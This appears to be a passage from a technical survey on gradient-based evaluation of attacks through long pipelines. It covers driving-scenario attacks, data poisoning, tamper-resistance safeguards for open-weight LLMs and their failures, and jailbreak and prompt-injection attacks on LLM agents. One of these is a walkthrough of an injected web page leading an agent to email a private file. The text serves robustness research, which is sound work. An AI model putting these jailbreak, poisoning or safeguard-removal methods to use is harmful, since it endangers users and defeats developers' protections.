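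If the attacker is ahead at 5° and heading 15° to the same side, this is negative. Turning further away reduces the distance slightly, because the attacker then pulls ahead more slowly. An attack that minimises distance therefore turns the attacker away, and each update strengthens the effect, even though the attacker could have caused a collision by braking.

Attackers behind the tested car have the opposite problem. The gradient lines them up with the car and they hit it from behind, which the tested car often can't prevent. Averaging the distance over the whole run is also the wrong loss to optimise, because it pulls vehicles back after they should have turned off.

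ReGentS cancels steering updates for vehicles that are ahead and turning away, and excludes parked vehicles and those that stay behind. It produced collisions in 90 of 149 recordings that originally had none, compared with 73 for KING. KING's 49% success rate was far below the roughly 80% it reached in CARLA, although the traffic and the trained driving policy also differed.

These faults are not evidence that the indirect path was needed. Yin and colleagues used a simulator that provides the exact gradient through the whole run, and their version of KING appears to use that gradient too. The bias comes from measuring success by distance and from the way cars steer, so restoring the indirect path would not remove it.

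A later attack includes the planner's reaction in the gradient. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) attacked two planners that drive from camera images. They could not differentiate through the video renderer, so they copied the part of each planner that chooses a route and trained a small network to feed it the true positions of nearby vehicles. This leaves out the planner's vision. They justified the omission by finding that each planner had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of its collisions on a driving benchmark.

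Finding 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per planner. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a search without gradients that renders every candidate would take 4,300 GPU-hours. When they rendered the scenes and ran the real planners, one planner collided in 32 of the 50 and the other in 26. On ordinary driving data, the copies missed nearly half of the real planners' collisions, so a failed search against a copy is weak evidence of safety.

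The gradients carried information about the particular planner. Training the planner DiffusionDrive on scenes found against a copy of itself lowered its collision rate by 18.3 points, compared with 6.7 points for scenes found against the other planner. But Seyam and colleagues did not run their attack without the path through the planner, so the guess by Hanselmann and colleagues remains untested.

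In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) choose where other vehicles start without differentiating the driving system. They train a small network on past runs to predict how hazardous a starting arrangement will be, and follow that network's gradient. A separate method then controls the vehicles during the run. This approach can test large driving systems such as Apollo and Autoware, but the gradient is only as good as the network's predictions.

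### An exact formula for a state the model never reached

A deep equilibrium model repeats one layer until its state stops changing, usually with a solver that speeds up the process. If the state has settled, there is a formula for the gradient that needs none of the intermediate states:

$$g = b_T\left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial d}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the derivatives are those at the settled state. Researchers call this the exact gradient. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, compared it with an unrolled gradient, which runs a few extra iterations from the solver's final state and backpropagates through only those. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that used 8 solver steps.

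| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps, "exact" gradient | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, "exact" gradient | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps, unrolled gradient | 37.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, unrolled gradient | 36.39% |
| Square, a search without gradients | 5.95% |

The attack with the "exact" gradient left the classifier slightly more accurate than it was without an attack, because 8 steps were too few for the state to settle. One more application of the layer would still have changed the state by over 75% of its size, so the formula gave the derivative of a settled state the model never reached.

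In the two-part pipeline with opposing effects, the true derivative after 8 steps is 0.28, but the formula for the settled state gives −1, which has the wrong sign.

This result is weaker evidence for partial gradients than it appears. Neither attack used the full gradient through the 8 solver steps that the model ran, although checkpointing could have provided it. The unrolled gradient was only the better of two approximations, and the gradient-free search found failures on most of the images that the unrolled-gradient attack did not break.

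On a model whose state did settle, Yang and colleagues compared attacks using the unrolled gradient with attacks using another estimate, computed alongside the forward pass. The model's accuracy was 42.67% under attack with the unrolled gradient and 49.81% with the other estimate. On a second model, with 50 solver steps, the difference was about 1 percentage point.

### Early loops in reasoning models

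Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Universal Reasoning Model* that gradients from early loops can add noise and instability to the training of looped models. They trained a small model with 8 loops to solve ARC-AGI 1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and varied how many of the final loops received a gradient.

| Loops with a gradient | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
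| Solved with one answer | 36.25% | 37.75% | 39.13% | 39.50% | 38.75% | 36.88% | 34.25% | 22.50% |

Leaving the first three loops out of the gradient raised the score by about 3 points, and keeping only the last loop lowered it by almost 14. The small gain disappeared when the model could give 1,000 answers per puzzle. Gao and colleagues also applied the loss only to loops that received a gradient, so the training objective changed along with the gradient window. They did not measure the noise in the gradients.

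An attacker has little reason to copy this choice. The backward signal fades in most of the looped language models Merin measured, so early loops would add little noise in those models. A training method can also improve a model's answers to new puzzles by fitting the training data less closely, but an attack only has to raise the loss on its target.

### Searching the whole horizon without a backward pass

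Evolution strategies estimate a gradient by running the complete pipeline with random changes to the perturbation. With $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$, whose entries are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a common form of the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\big[L(d+\epsilon_i) - L(d-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

Each vector that raises the loss shifts the estimate towards itself. On average, the estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean loss over random changes of size $\sigma$. The steps don't need to be differentiable, memory use does not grow with the length of the pipeline, and the runs can be done in parallel.

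Smoothing removes the problem in the angle-doubling pipeline. The loss at $d+0.5$ minus the loss at $d-0.5$ always lies between 0.8 and 1.2, whether the pipeline has 3 steps or 20, so two forward runs give a better direction than billions of exact gradients.

The method needs many runs when the perturbation has many coordinates. If the loss is close to linear over the distance $\sigma$, the estimate's typical error relative to the gradient is $\sqrt{(P+1)/n}$ for a perturbation with $P$ coordinates and $n$ pairs of runs. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, about 3,100 pairs bring the error down to the size of the gradient. Computing the exact gradient with checkpointing takes about as much compute as three forward runs, roughly 2,000 times less. With one vehicle in KING's test, $P$ is 160 and the same accuracy takes 161 pairs. Even there, CMA-ES, a method from the same family, found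 fewer collisions than the direct path in the same time.

Running only $k$ steps for each estimate saves time but brings back truncation bias. Persistent evolution strategies, which researchers use to train learned optimisers, avoid that bias. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, introduced the method, which keeps $N$ copies of the pipeline and works as follows:

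1. For each copy, draw fresh noise, add it to the perturbation and run the next $k$ steps from where that copy stopped.
2. Add the fresh noise to a running total for that copy.
3. Multiply the segment's loss by the running total, average over the copies and divide by $\sigma^2$.

Summed over segments, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \xi_t^{(i)} L_t^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_t^{(i)} = \sum_{\tau \le t}\epsilon_\tau^{(i)}$$

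where $t$ counts segments and $L_t^{(i)}$ is the loss of copy $i$ in segment $t$. If only the final loss matters, $L_t$ can be the change in the loss between the segment's start and end, because those changes add up to the final loss.

Each update in persistent evolution strategies takes $Nk$ forward steps, compared with $NT$ for ordinary evolution strategies with $N$ runs. The method stores one state and one running total per copy. With 1,000 copies, Vicol and colleagues got almost the same performance as with the exact gradient on a version of the influence-balancing problem. In a small learning-rate problem with many local optima, optimization with the exact gradient got stuck, while persistent evolution strategies reached a substantially better solution.

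A truncated gradient can also be part of the estimate. Vicol and colleagues backpropagated through the latest segment and used random changes only to estimate the influence of earlier segments, which reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100. This method requires the steps in the latest segment to be differentiable.

Most attackers gain little from the persistent version. It saves time by updating the perturbation during a run, but an attacker's document or image normally has to stay the same throughout. Without those updates, it takes as many forward steps as the ordinary version. If the perturbation enters only at the start, as in DiffPure, noise from later segments has no effect on the output and only makes the estimate less precise. The method suits very long pipelines where the perturbation acts at every step and the attacker can adjust it during the run.

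### Choosing a partial gradient

A partial gradient is a sound choice when the part it keeps can produce a successful attack on its own and the rest is too slow to compute or too erratic to use. KING meets the first condition because the attacker's own motion can cause a collision. A gradient truncated to any short window does not meet it for DiffPure, because that gradient is zero.

The evaluator should confirm the choice by running both attacks on a few inputs for the same time and comparing the final loss of the complete pipeline. A second comparison after the same number of iterations shows whether the partial gradient gives better directions or only faster updates. If the updates are only faster, the advantage may disappear in a longer attack, and an attacker with more compute could do better with the full gradient.

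The comparison is valid only for the system tested. A stronger defence may react more to the attack, making the omitted path more important, so the evaluator should repeat the test when the defence changes. A gradient-free search is also worth adding. If it succeeds where both gradient attacks fail, as it did on the deep equilibrium model, their failure is not evidence of robustness.

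## Attacks and safeguards that act through a training run

In a training run, the state is the model's weights and each step updates them. An attacker can alter some of the training data, which is known as data poisoning. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and continue training, so the developer wants starting weights that keep the model safe through a run someone else controls. Both the attacker and the developer must judge a choice by its effect after hundreds or thousands of steps. The methods below replace that long run with a much shorter one.

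### The two-level problem

Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, treat data poisoning as a case of two-level (bilevel) optimisation:

$$\min_d\; L(\theta^*(d)), \qquad \theta^*(d) = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell(\theta, d)$$

In the inner problem, the victim trains weights $\theta$ to minimise the training loss $\ell$ on data that includes the perturbation $d$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $d$ so that the trained weights do what the attacker wants. ($L$ is low here when the attack succeeds.)

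Deep networks have many solutions, and which one the victim reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data, so the attacker needs a derivative through the training run itself. If training always settles at a single solution, the formula for deep equilibrium models gives the gradient from the final weights alone. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\gamma$, the derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is $I - \gamma H_t$, where $H_t$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss.

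Poisoned data enters at every step whose batch contains a poisoned example, so a short window keeps part of the gradient. The developer's choice, the starting weights $\theta_0$, enters only once. The full gradient is then

$$b_0 = b_T\,(I-\gamma H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\gamma H_0)$$

and any shorter window gives zero, as it does for DiffPure.

### MetaPoison

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, made image classifiers trained from scratch mislabel one chosen target image by slightly altering about 1% of the training images, which kept their correct labels. Earlier researchers had differentiated through much longer stretches of training, but their attack worked only on simple models and failed on deep networks. They concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other models do. MetaPoison's success shows that they drew this conclusion from a weak attack.

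The method works as follows:

1. Train 24 networks from different random starts, and stop each at a different epoch (one pass through the training data).
2. From each network's current weights, take two training steps on data that includes the poisoned images.
3. Measure how close each network now is to giving the target the wrong label, and average over the 24 networks.
4. Differentiate this average through the two steps, update the poisoned images, and bring them back within the size limit.
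5. Train every network for one more epoch on clean data. Restart any network that has reached the last epoch from new random weights.
6. Repeat from the second step, 60 times in all.

The victim trains for 80,000 steps (200 epochs of 400 updates), so a two-step look-ahead leaves out almost all of later training's effect on the weights. It also leaves out any build-up from earlier poisoned updates, because the 24 networks advance on clean data. In the terms used for short-horizon bias, this is a wrong loss rather than a missing path, since the derivative of the two-step loss is complete.

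Averaging compensates by covering the whole run in short pieces. If the poisoned images push the weights towards the wrong label from starting points throughout training, the pushes can add up over 80,000 steps, as long as later training does not cancel them. The random restarts are also meant to stop the images from fitting only one network. An exact gradient through a single complete run would not solve that problem, because the victim's run will be different.

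Huang and colleagues tested these parts separately. Images made with a single network were ineffective, and success levelled off at about 24 networks. Success was 60% with restarts from new random weights and 51% without them. If each figure comes from 100 victims, that gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. Looking ahead one step worked worse than looking ahead two, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better. Even twelve steps are a tiny fraction of the run, so these results don't rule out a benefit from a long window. The paper also cites a theorem by Shaban and colleagues to support short windows, but the theorem assumes a form of convexity that deep networks lack.

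The two-step loss was a poor guide to whether the attack worked. A network mislabels the target only when its loss is below zero. In one test, the two-step loss fell from about 9 to about 4 during the first 25 updates of the images and then levelled off. Networks trained fully on the images still mislabelled the target, and did so more often as the attack continued to 200 updates. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the networks and image classes tested.

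### Gradient matching

Later in 2020, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, dispensed with unrolled steps. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the loss for giving the target the wrong label, and let $g_p(d)$ be the average training gradient of the poisoned images. The attack minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\, g_p(d)\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert\,\lVert g_p(d)\rVert}$$

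at the fixed weights of one network trained on clean data. When the two gradients point the same way, a victim who trains normally on the poisoned images also learns the wrong label.

Gradient matching does not look further ahead than MetaPoison. After one training step on the poisoned images, the attacker's loss is approximately

$$L(\theta - \gamma g_p) \approx L(\theta) - \gamma\,\langle g_{\text{adv}},\, g_p\rangle$$

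so lining up the gradients is close to a one-step look-ahead that ignores the gradients' lengths. The attack relies on the match carrying over to weights it never saw. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the angle stays below 90 degrees by some margin throughout training and the updates are small enough, every update lowers the attacker's loss. The attack enforces the match at only one set of weights, but when they measured the angle while a victim trained on poisoned data, its average stayed below 90 degrees in every epoch.

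The table gives their comparison of the two attacks. The success rates are for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a limit of 16/255.

| | MetaPoison | *Witches' Brew* |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps differentiated | 2 | None |
| Networks used | 24 | 1 |
| Compute, in epochs of normal training | About 8,900 | About 1, plus a trained network |
| Estimated time for ImageNet | Over 500 GPU-days | Under 4 GPU-hours |
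| Success | 42.5% | 90% |

The methods differ in other ways, so these results don't show that unrolling made the attack weaker. *Witches' Brew* also differentiates through the random crops and flips that victims often apply to training images. Without this step, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim used crops and flips. With it, the rate was 91.25%. As with MetaPoison's restarts, the attack improved when it accounted for randomness in the victim's training run.

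### TAR and its simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took the developer's side. Their method, TAR, trains a language model so that its safeguards survive fine-tuning by an attacker. The main version tries to keep the model from answering questions related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It chooses the weights by solving

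$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack of $K = 64$ steps, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low if the attacked model is still uncertain about hazardous text, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ preserves its other abilities. TAR measures the first loss at several points along each simulated attack, so shorter attacks count too.

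Differentiating through 64 updates of a model with 8 billion parameters takes a lot of memory. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights, as if the attack had added a constant to them. This replaces every factor $I - \gamma H_t$ in the formula for $b_0$ with the identity, so it is equivalent to BPDA with the identity function standing in for the whole training run.

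The approximation gets worse as the run gets longer. In a direction where $\gamma$ times the curvature is 0.01, the true factor is 0.53 after 64 steps of plain gradient descent and 0.00004 after 1,000. TAR's simulated attackers use the optimiser AdamW, whose factors differ. Lengthening the simulations therefore makes the attack more realistic but the gradient less accurate.

The protected model averaged 35.2% on biology questions after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most or all of them 500 steps long. Random guessing gives 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%, and models with earlier safeguards scored 61% to 66%. The protection lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

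Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions with $K$ set to 8, 16, 32 and 64, and attacked each for 1,000 steps with data that TAR had not used. In every case, the attacker's loss stayed high for a while and then fell. Larger values of $K$ made this plateau higher and longer. This is the most direct evidence that the horizon matters, because the researchers varied it while keeping the attack the same. But they tested only one kind of attack and reported the attacker's loss rather than the model's answers. Longer simulations also take more compute, so part of the benefit may come from extra training.

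### How a short horizon can look durable

A safeguard can work in a short simulated attack but fail in a longer one. When Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's loss directly, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss stayed low later in the attack. They therefore changed the objective to maximise uncertainty instead.

A safeguard can also pass much longer tests and fail soon afterwards. Suppose an attack starts on a nearly flat part of the loss, where its progress grows by 1% per step, and the model has recovered the hazardous knowledge once progress reaches 1. The order of the training data determines the starting value of progress.

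| Starting progress | After 64 steps | After 500 steps | Recovery at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0019 | 0.14 | 695 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00019 | 0.014 | 926 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000019 | 0.0014 | 1,158 |

The safeguard stays intact in a 500-step test for all three data orders, but it breaks in a 1,000-step test for two of them. None of the attacks in the 64-step simulations comes close to succeeding, so training against those simulations gives the developer little reason to prefer the third row to the first.

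Different settings can have the same effect as a longer run. If the attacker finds settings that make progress grow by 2% per step, recovery from the lowest starting value takes 582 steps instead of 1,158. If an evaluation both changes the settings and exceeds the training horizon, it can't show which of the two broke the safeguard.

TAR's results resemble this example. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with five data orders, the attacker's loss stayed on its plateau for about 500 steps every time and varied widely afterwards.

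### Later tests of TAR

They ran those repeats because of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which reran three of TAR's own attacks on the published model with the published code. In the original results, two of the attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% accuracy. With five random data orders per attack, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues then found that a fault in a software library had restricted their original tests to data orders already used in TAR's training.

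*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) retrained the other version of TAR, which protects a model's refusals of harmful requests. The paper's two main attacks involve no fine-tuning. One edits the weights to suppress refusal, and the other supplies the first words of a compliant reply.

The table sets these findings beside two from the TAR paper.

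| What changed | Attack length | Result | Is the short horizon to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of TAR's simulations | 1,000 steps | Longer simulations delayed recovery | Yes |
| Order of the data | 1,000 steps | Over 60% accuracy in the best of five runs | Probably in part |
| Fine-tuning settings | 1,000 steps | Accuracy mostly recovered, more reliably | Unclear |
| Type of attack missing from the simulations | 500 steps | 58.7% accuracy, or 29.7% once TAR simulated it | No |
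| Wording of the questions | None | Over 45% accuracy on TAR's first release | No |
| Edit to the weights | None | Harmful replies rose from 5% to 26% | No |

**Data order.** Qi and colleagues ran all their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results do not show when the safeguard gave way. The five repeats by Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that for at least one attack, a new data order mattered only after about 500 steps, so both the order and the length contributed to the failure. Sensitivity to data order does not by itself point to a short horizon, because Qi and colleagues also found it in RepNoise, a safeguard that pushes the model's internal representation of harmful material towards noise without simulating any attacks.

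Qi and colleagues found extremely large gradients in the first few steps of attacks on TAR, and they suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. Keeping the early updates small made the attack reliable. This weakness appears within the first 64 steps, so longer simulations would not necessarily remove it. It also resembles the early explosion that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to prevent by changing the objective. But the successful attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and nobody has reported whether they would have worked within 64.

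**Type of attack.** The clearest failure unrelated to the horizon is in the TAR paper. An early version of TAR did badly against attacks that alternate between fine-tuning on two kinds of data. Adding a 64-step simulation of this type to training lowered accuracy after the 500-step attacks by 29 points, although the simulations were no longer than before. TAR therefore resisted longer attacks of a type simulated in training much better than attacks of a new type.

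The last two failures in the table involve no fine-tuning steps, so no horizon could have prevented them. Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the problem with question wording to hazardous material that was accidentally included in their training data. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the corrected release no longer had this problem, but found that it handled harmless biology questions poorly.

The weight edit raised harmful replies from 13% to 85% in the unprotected model but succeeded much less often against TAR. Kuo and colleagues also report one fine-tuning comparison, in which attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time against TAR and 76.6% without a safeguard. Their version of TAR used simulations of only 4 to 16 steps. The original, which used longer simulations, might have done better, but a single figure for each safeguard isn't enough to tell how much the shorter simulations weakened TAR.

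### Choosing the length of a test

An evaluator can separate the two kinds of failure by first attacking the safeguard within its training horizon, using new data orders, settings and types of attack. A failure at this stage is not a horizon failure. The evaluator can then lengthen the same attacks, changing nothing else, and record the model's accuracy along the way. Each length needs several data orders, because an average over a few runs can hide an early recovery.

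The attacker's budget, not the length of the simulations, should determine how long the longest test runs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard that survives only 500 or 1,000 steps therefore protects against careless users but hardly slows a determined attacker.

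The number of steps an attack needs is not a reliable sign that a model has lost the knowledge, because two models can hold the same information and respond differently to a weight update. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) examines a model whose resistance to tampering earlier work had credited to safer pretraining. It reproduces that resistance in another model with little effort by changing the model's parameterisation, the way its weights encode what it computes.

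Published safeguards are also hard to compare by the number of steps they survive. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, so it offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 models. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still listed tamper resistance as a central unsolved problem, because available safeguards typically fail against some of the changes an attacker can make to the weights.

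## Language-model agents and other systems that sample their steps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. A tiny change to the prompt shifts the probabilities but almost always leaves the drawn token the same, so the token's derivative is zero, as it is for rounding. An agent built on such a model also calls tools, such as search engines and mail servers, which return answers without derivatives. Those answers may also depend on things the evaluator does not control, such as what other people have posted on a website since the last run.

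### A five-step agent run

Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare for a meeting, and an attacker controls the text of a web page that the agent will read.

1. The model reads the request and writes a call that opens the page.
2. The browser returns the page with the attacker's text in it.
3. The model reads the page and writes a call that searches the user's files.
4. The file system returns the matching files.
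5. The model reads everything so far and writes a call that sends an email.

The attack succeeds if the email sends a private file to a stranger. The table lists the causal links from the attacker's text to that outcome and marks the ones that greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) covers. GCG is the best-known gradient attack on language models and usually raises the probability of a text the evaluator chose in advance.

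| Link | Derivative? | Covered by GCG? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text to the page the browser returns (step 2) | No | No, GCG assumes the text arrives unchanged |
| Page to the token probabilities for the file search (step 3) | Yes | Yes, for one fixed wording of the search |
| Token probabilities to the search the model writes (step 3) | No | No |
| Search to the files returned (step 4) | No | No |
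| Page, search and files to the token probabilities for the email (step 5) | Yes | Only with a recorded run |
| Email call to the email's delivery | No | No |

The attacker's text stays in the model's context, so it acts directly on step 5 as well as step 3. An evaluator can record one run, hold its search and files fixed, and differentiate the probability of a harmful email with respect to that text. This resembles KING's direct path in the driving tests. The resulting gradient omits the page's effect on the search and files, so the attack may produce text that works only after a search the model no longer makes.

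Harm can also occur before the last step. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences on two models against nine jailbreaks (attacks that get a model past its safety training). They found that planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even when a defence had filtered the final reply. An evaluator who scores only the final reply would count those runs as failed attacks.

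### Fixed targets

GCG comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It adds a string of tokens $d$ to a harmful request $x$ and minimises

$$-\log P(y^* \mid x, d) = -\sum_{t}\log P(y^*_t \mid x, d, y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{t-1})$$

where $y^*$ is the fixed target, usually a short opening that agrees to the request. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so GCG differentiates as if each position could hold a blend of tokens. It uses this gradient only to propose replacements. It then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The usual settings try 512 candidates in each of 500 iterations to optimise just 20 tokens.

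The method assumes that if a model begins by agreeing, it will go on to provide the harmful content. The same paper warns that aiming only for an agreeable first token could produce a string that makes the model ignore the request and agree to something harmless.

A fixed target is the wrong loss, because a likely opening is not the failure that the evaluator is testing for. The gradient is also missing a path, because each term in the sum takes the earlier target tokens as given. It therefore leaves out how $d$ changes the text the model would write by itself and, in an agent, how the tools would respond to that text.

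Suppose one string makes the model produce the target opening 60% of the time. Harm follows that opening 5% of the time and never follows any other, so the total probability of a harmful answer is 3%. A second string produces the target opening only 10% of the time, but harm follows it 80% of the time and follows other openings 30% of the time, for a total of 35%. GCG ranks the first string higher because that string makes the target opening more likely.

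*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model still completed its answer harmlessly.

### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, gives a gradient for the outcome of the whole run without differentiating through the sampling or the tools. Let $\tau$ be a complete run and $R(\tau)$ its reward, a number that is high when the attack succeeds. At step $t$ the model writes $a_t$ and the tools return $o_t$. Let $h_t$ be the rest of the run up to that point. The probability of the run is

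$$P(\tau \mid d) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t, d)\; q(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities and $q$ the tools'. Because $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_d\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_d P(\tau \mid d) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_d \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, d)\Big]$$

The tools' factors drop out because they do not contain $d$. The attacker runs the agent many times, scores each run, and makes the text of high-scoring runs more likely. DiffBreak's theorem also starts from the idea that the attacker changes how often each output occurs.

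If a tool does react to the attacker's text, the estimator misses a path. For example, when a search engine ranks pages by their content, $q$ depends on $d$.

The formula still requires the model's weights, because it differentiates the probability of the text the model wrote. An attacker without the weights can have a second model write the attacks and apply the same formula to that model's parameters. The attacker then needs only sampled runs and their final rewards from the target, much as with evolution strategies.

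The main drawback is high variance, because one reward multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, including those that did not affect the outcome. Subtracting the average reward from $R$ as a baseline reduces the variance without changing the expected gradient.

Suppose the model makes one yes-or-no choice per step, each currently with even odds, and $d$ shifts the log-odds of "yes" at every step. The table shows how many runs the attacker must average for the gradient estimate to be two standard errors from zero when the average reward is the baseline.

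| Steps | Success depends on the first choice only | Success needs "yes" at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | About 120 |
| 10 | 36 | About 4,100 |
| 20 | 76 | 4.2 million |

When only the first choice matters, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, far more slowly than for exact gradients in the chaotic angle-doubling pipeline. When every choice matters, the number roughly doubles with each step because successful runs become rarer. At 20 steps, only one run in a million earns a reward.

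Evaluators can make rewards more frequent by giving partial credit for progress, such as a suspicious first tool call, but the attack then optimises the wrong loss again.

*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024) keeps the sampling but makes it differentiable. Each random draw produces a set of weights over the whole vocabulary instead of a single token, and the model takes these weights as its next input. A safety classifier scores the weighted answer, and the gradient runs from that score through every decoding step to the prompt. Because the deployed model takes whole tokens as input, this is the gradient of a surrogate. It also covers only the text the model generates before its first tool call, since tools need definite inputs and a mail server, for example, can't accept a blend of two addresses.

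### Scoring the model's own answers

Geisler and colleagues replaced GCG's fixed target with a reward from a judge, a language model that estimates whether an answer is harmful. At each iteration they collect up to four answers: the usual target opening, a random draw, the model's most likely answer, and the likeliest harmful answer found so far. The baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others:

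$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(y_j)\Big]\,\nabla_d \log P(y_i \mid x, d)$$

The attack moves towards answers that are more harmful than the rest and away from less harmful ones. The table shows success rates on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The researchers also changed the loss in a version of PGD for text.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, judged answers | PGD, fixed target | PGD, judged answers |
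|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new loss needs more compute per iteration, but on Llama 3 it beat a longer run of standard GCG at most time budgets, so extra compute doesn't explain the gain. With GCG, the same judge guided the attack and scored it, which could have favored answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes. PGD used one judge to guide the attack and another to score it, and its success rate still rose on every model, though only by 5 points on Llama 2.

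The simplest use of the estimator, adding one random draw to the fixed target, left the success rate on Llama 3 at about 35%. Adding the harmful answer found so far raised it to 56%, and then adding the most likely answer raised it to 73%. Three of these four answers are not random draws, so the formula no longer gives an unbiased gradient. Geisler and colleagues accepted this bias to avoid sampling many harmless answers.

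The choice of loss mattered more than the gradient. GCG uses its gradient to propose replacements and its loss to choose among them, and Geisler and colleagues varied the two separately. Random replacements chosen with the new loss beat standard GCG by a large margin. Replacements proposed with the old fixed-target gradient also worked well when chosen with the new loss. Random proposals were still the worst under either loss, so the gradient did carry some information. The researchers suspect that the gradient matters little because GCG tries 512 varied candidates at each step.

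The attack still has a short horizon, because it scores at most 128 tokens of each answer while the final evaluation covers 512. This did not visibly weaken the attack. On Llama 3, its success rate rose from 66% at 128 tokens to 73% at 512, partly because models sometimes refuse at first and then answer anyway.

The largest relative gain was against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to break off harmful answers. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with a fixed target and 23% with the new loss. The paper's headline figure of 50% comes from an easier test, which uses only requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model and starts from the harmful answers that model gave. If those requests are the 73% in the table, half of them is about 37% of all requests.

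All these tests attack single answers from models without tools. They show that scoring sampled outcomes can work over a few hundred tokens, but successes are rarer in a long agent run and each sample takes more compute.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations re-evaluated defences for language models on a larger scale. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The defences fall into four groups:

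- *Prompting.* Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add markers, reminders or optimised text to the prompt.
- *Training.* Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- *Filtering.* Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to block suspicious text.
- *Secret checks.* Data Sentinel and MELON run the model on a hidden prompt to see whether outside text has changed its behaviour.

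The researchers chose among four kinds of attack for each defence. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed texts, saw the defended system's response and a score, and updated its weights. The search attack kept a pool of promising texts and used a language model to improve them, with up to 800 queries. The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

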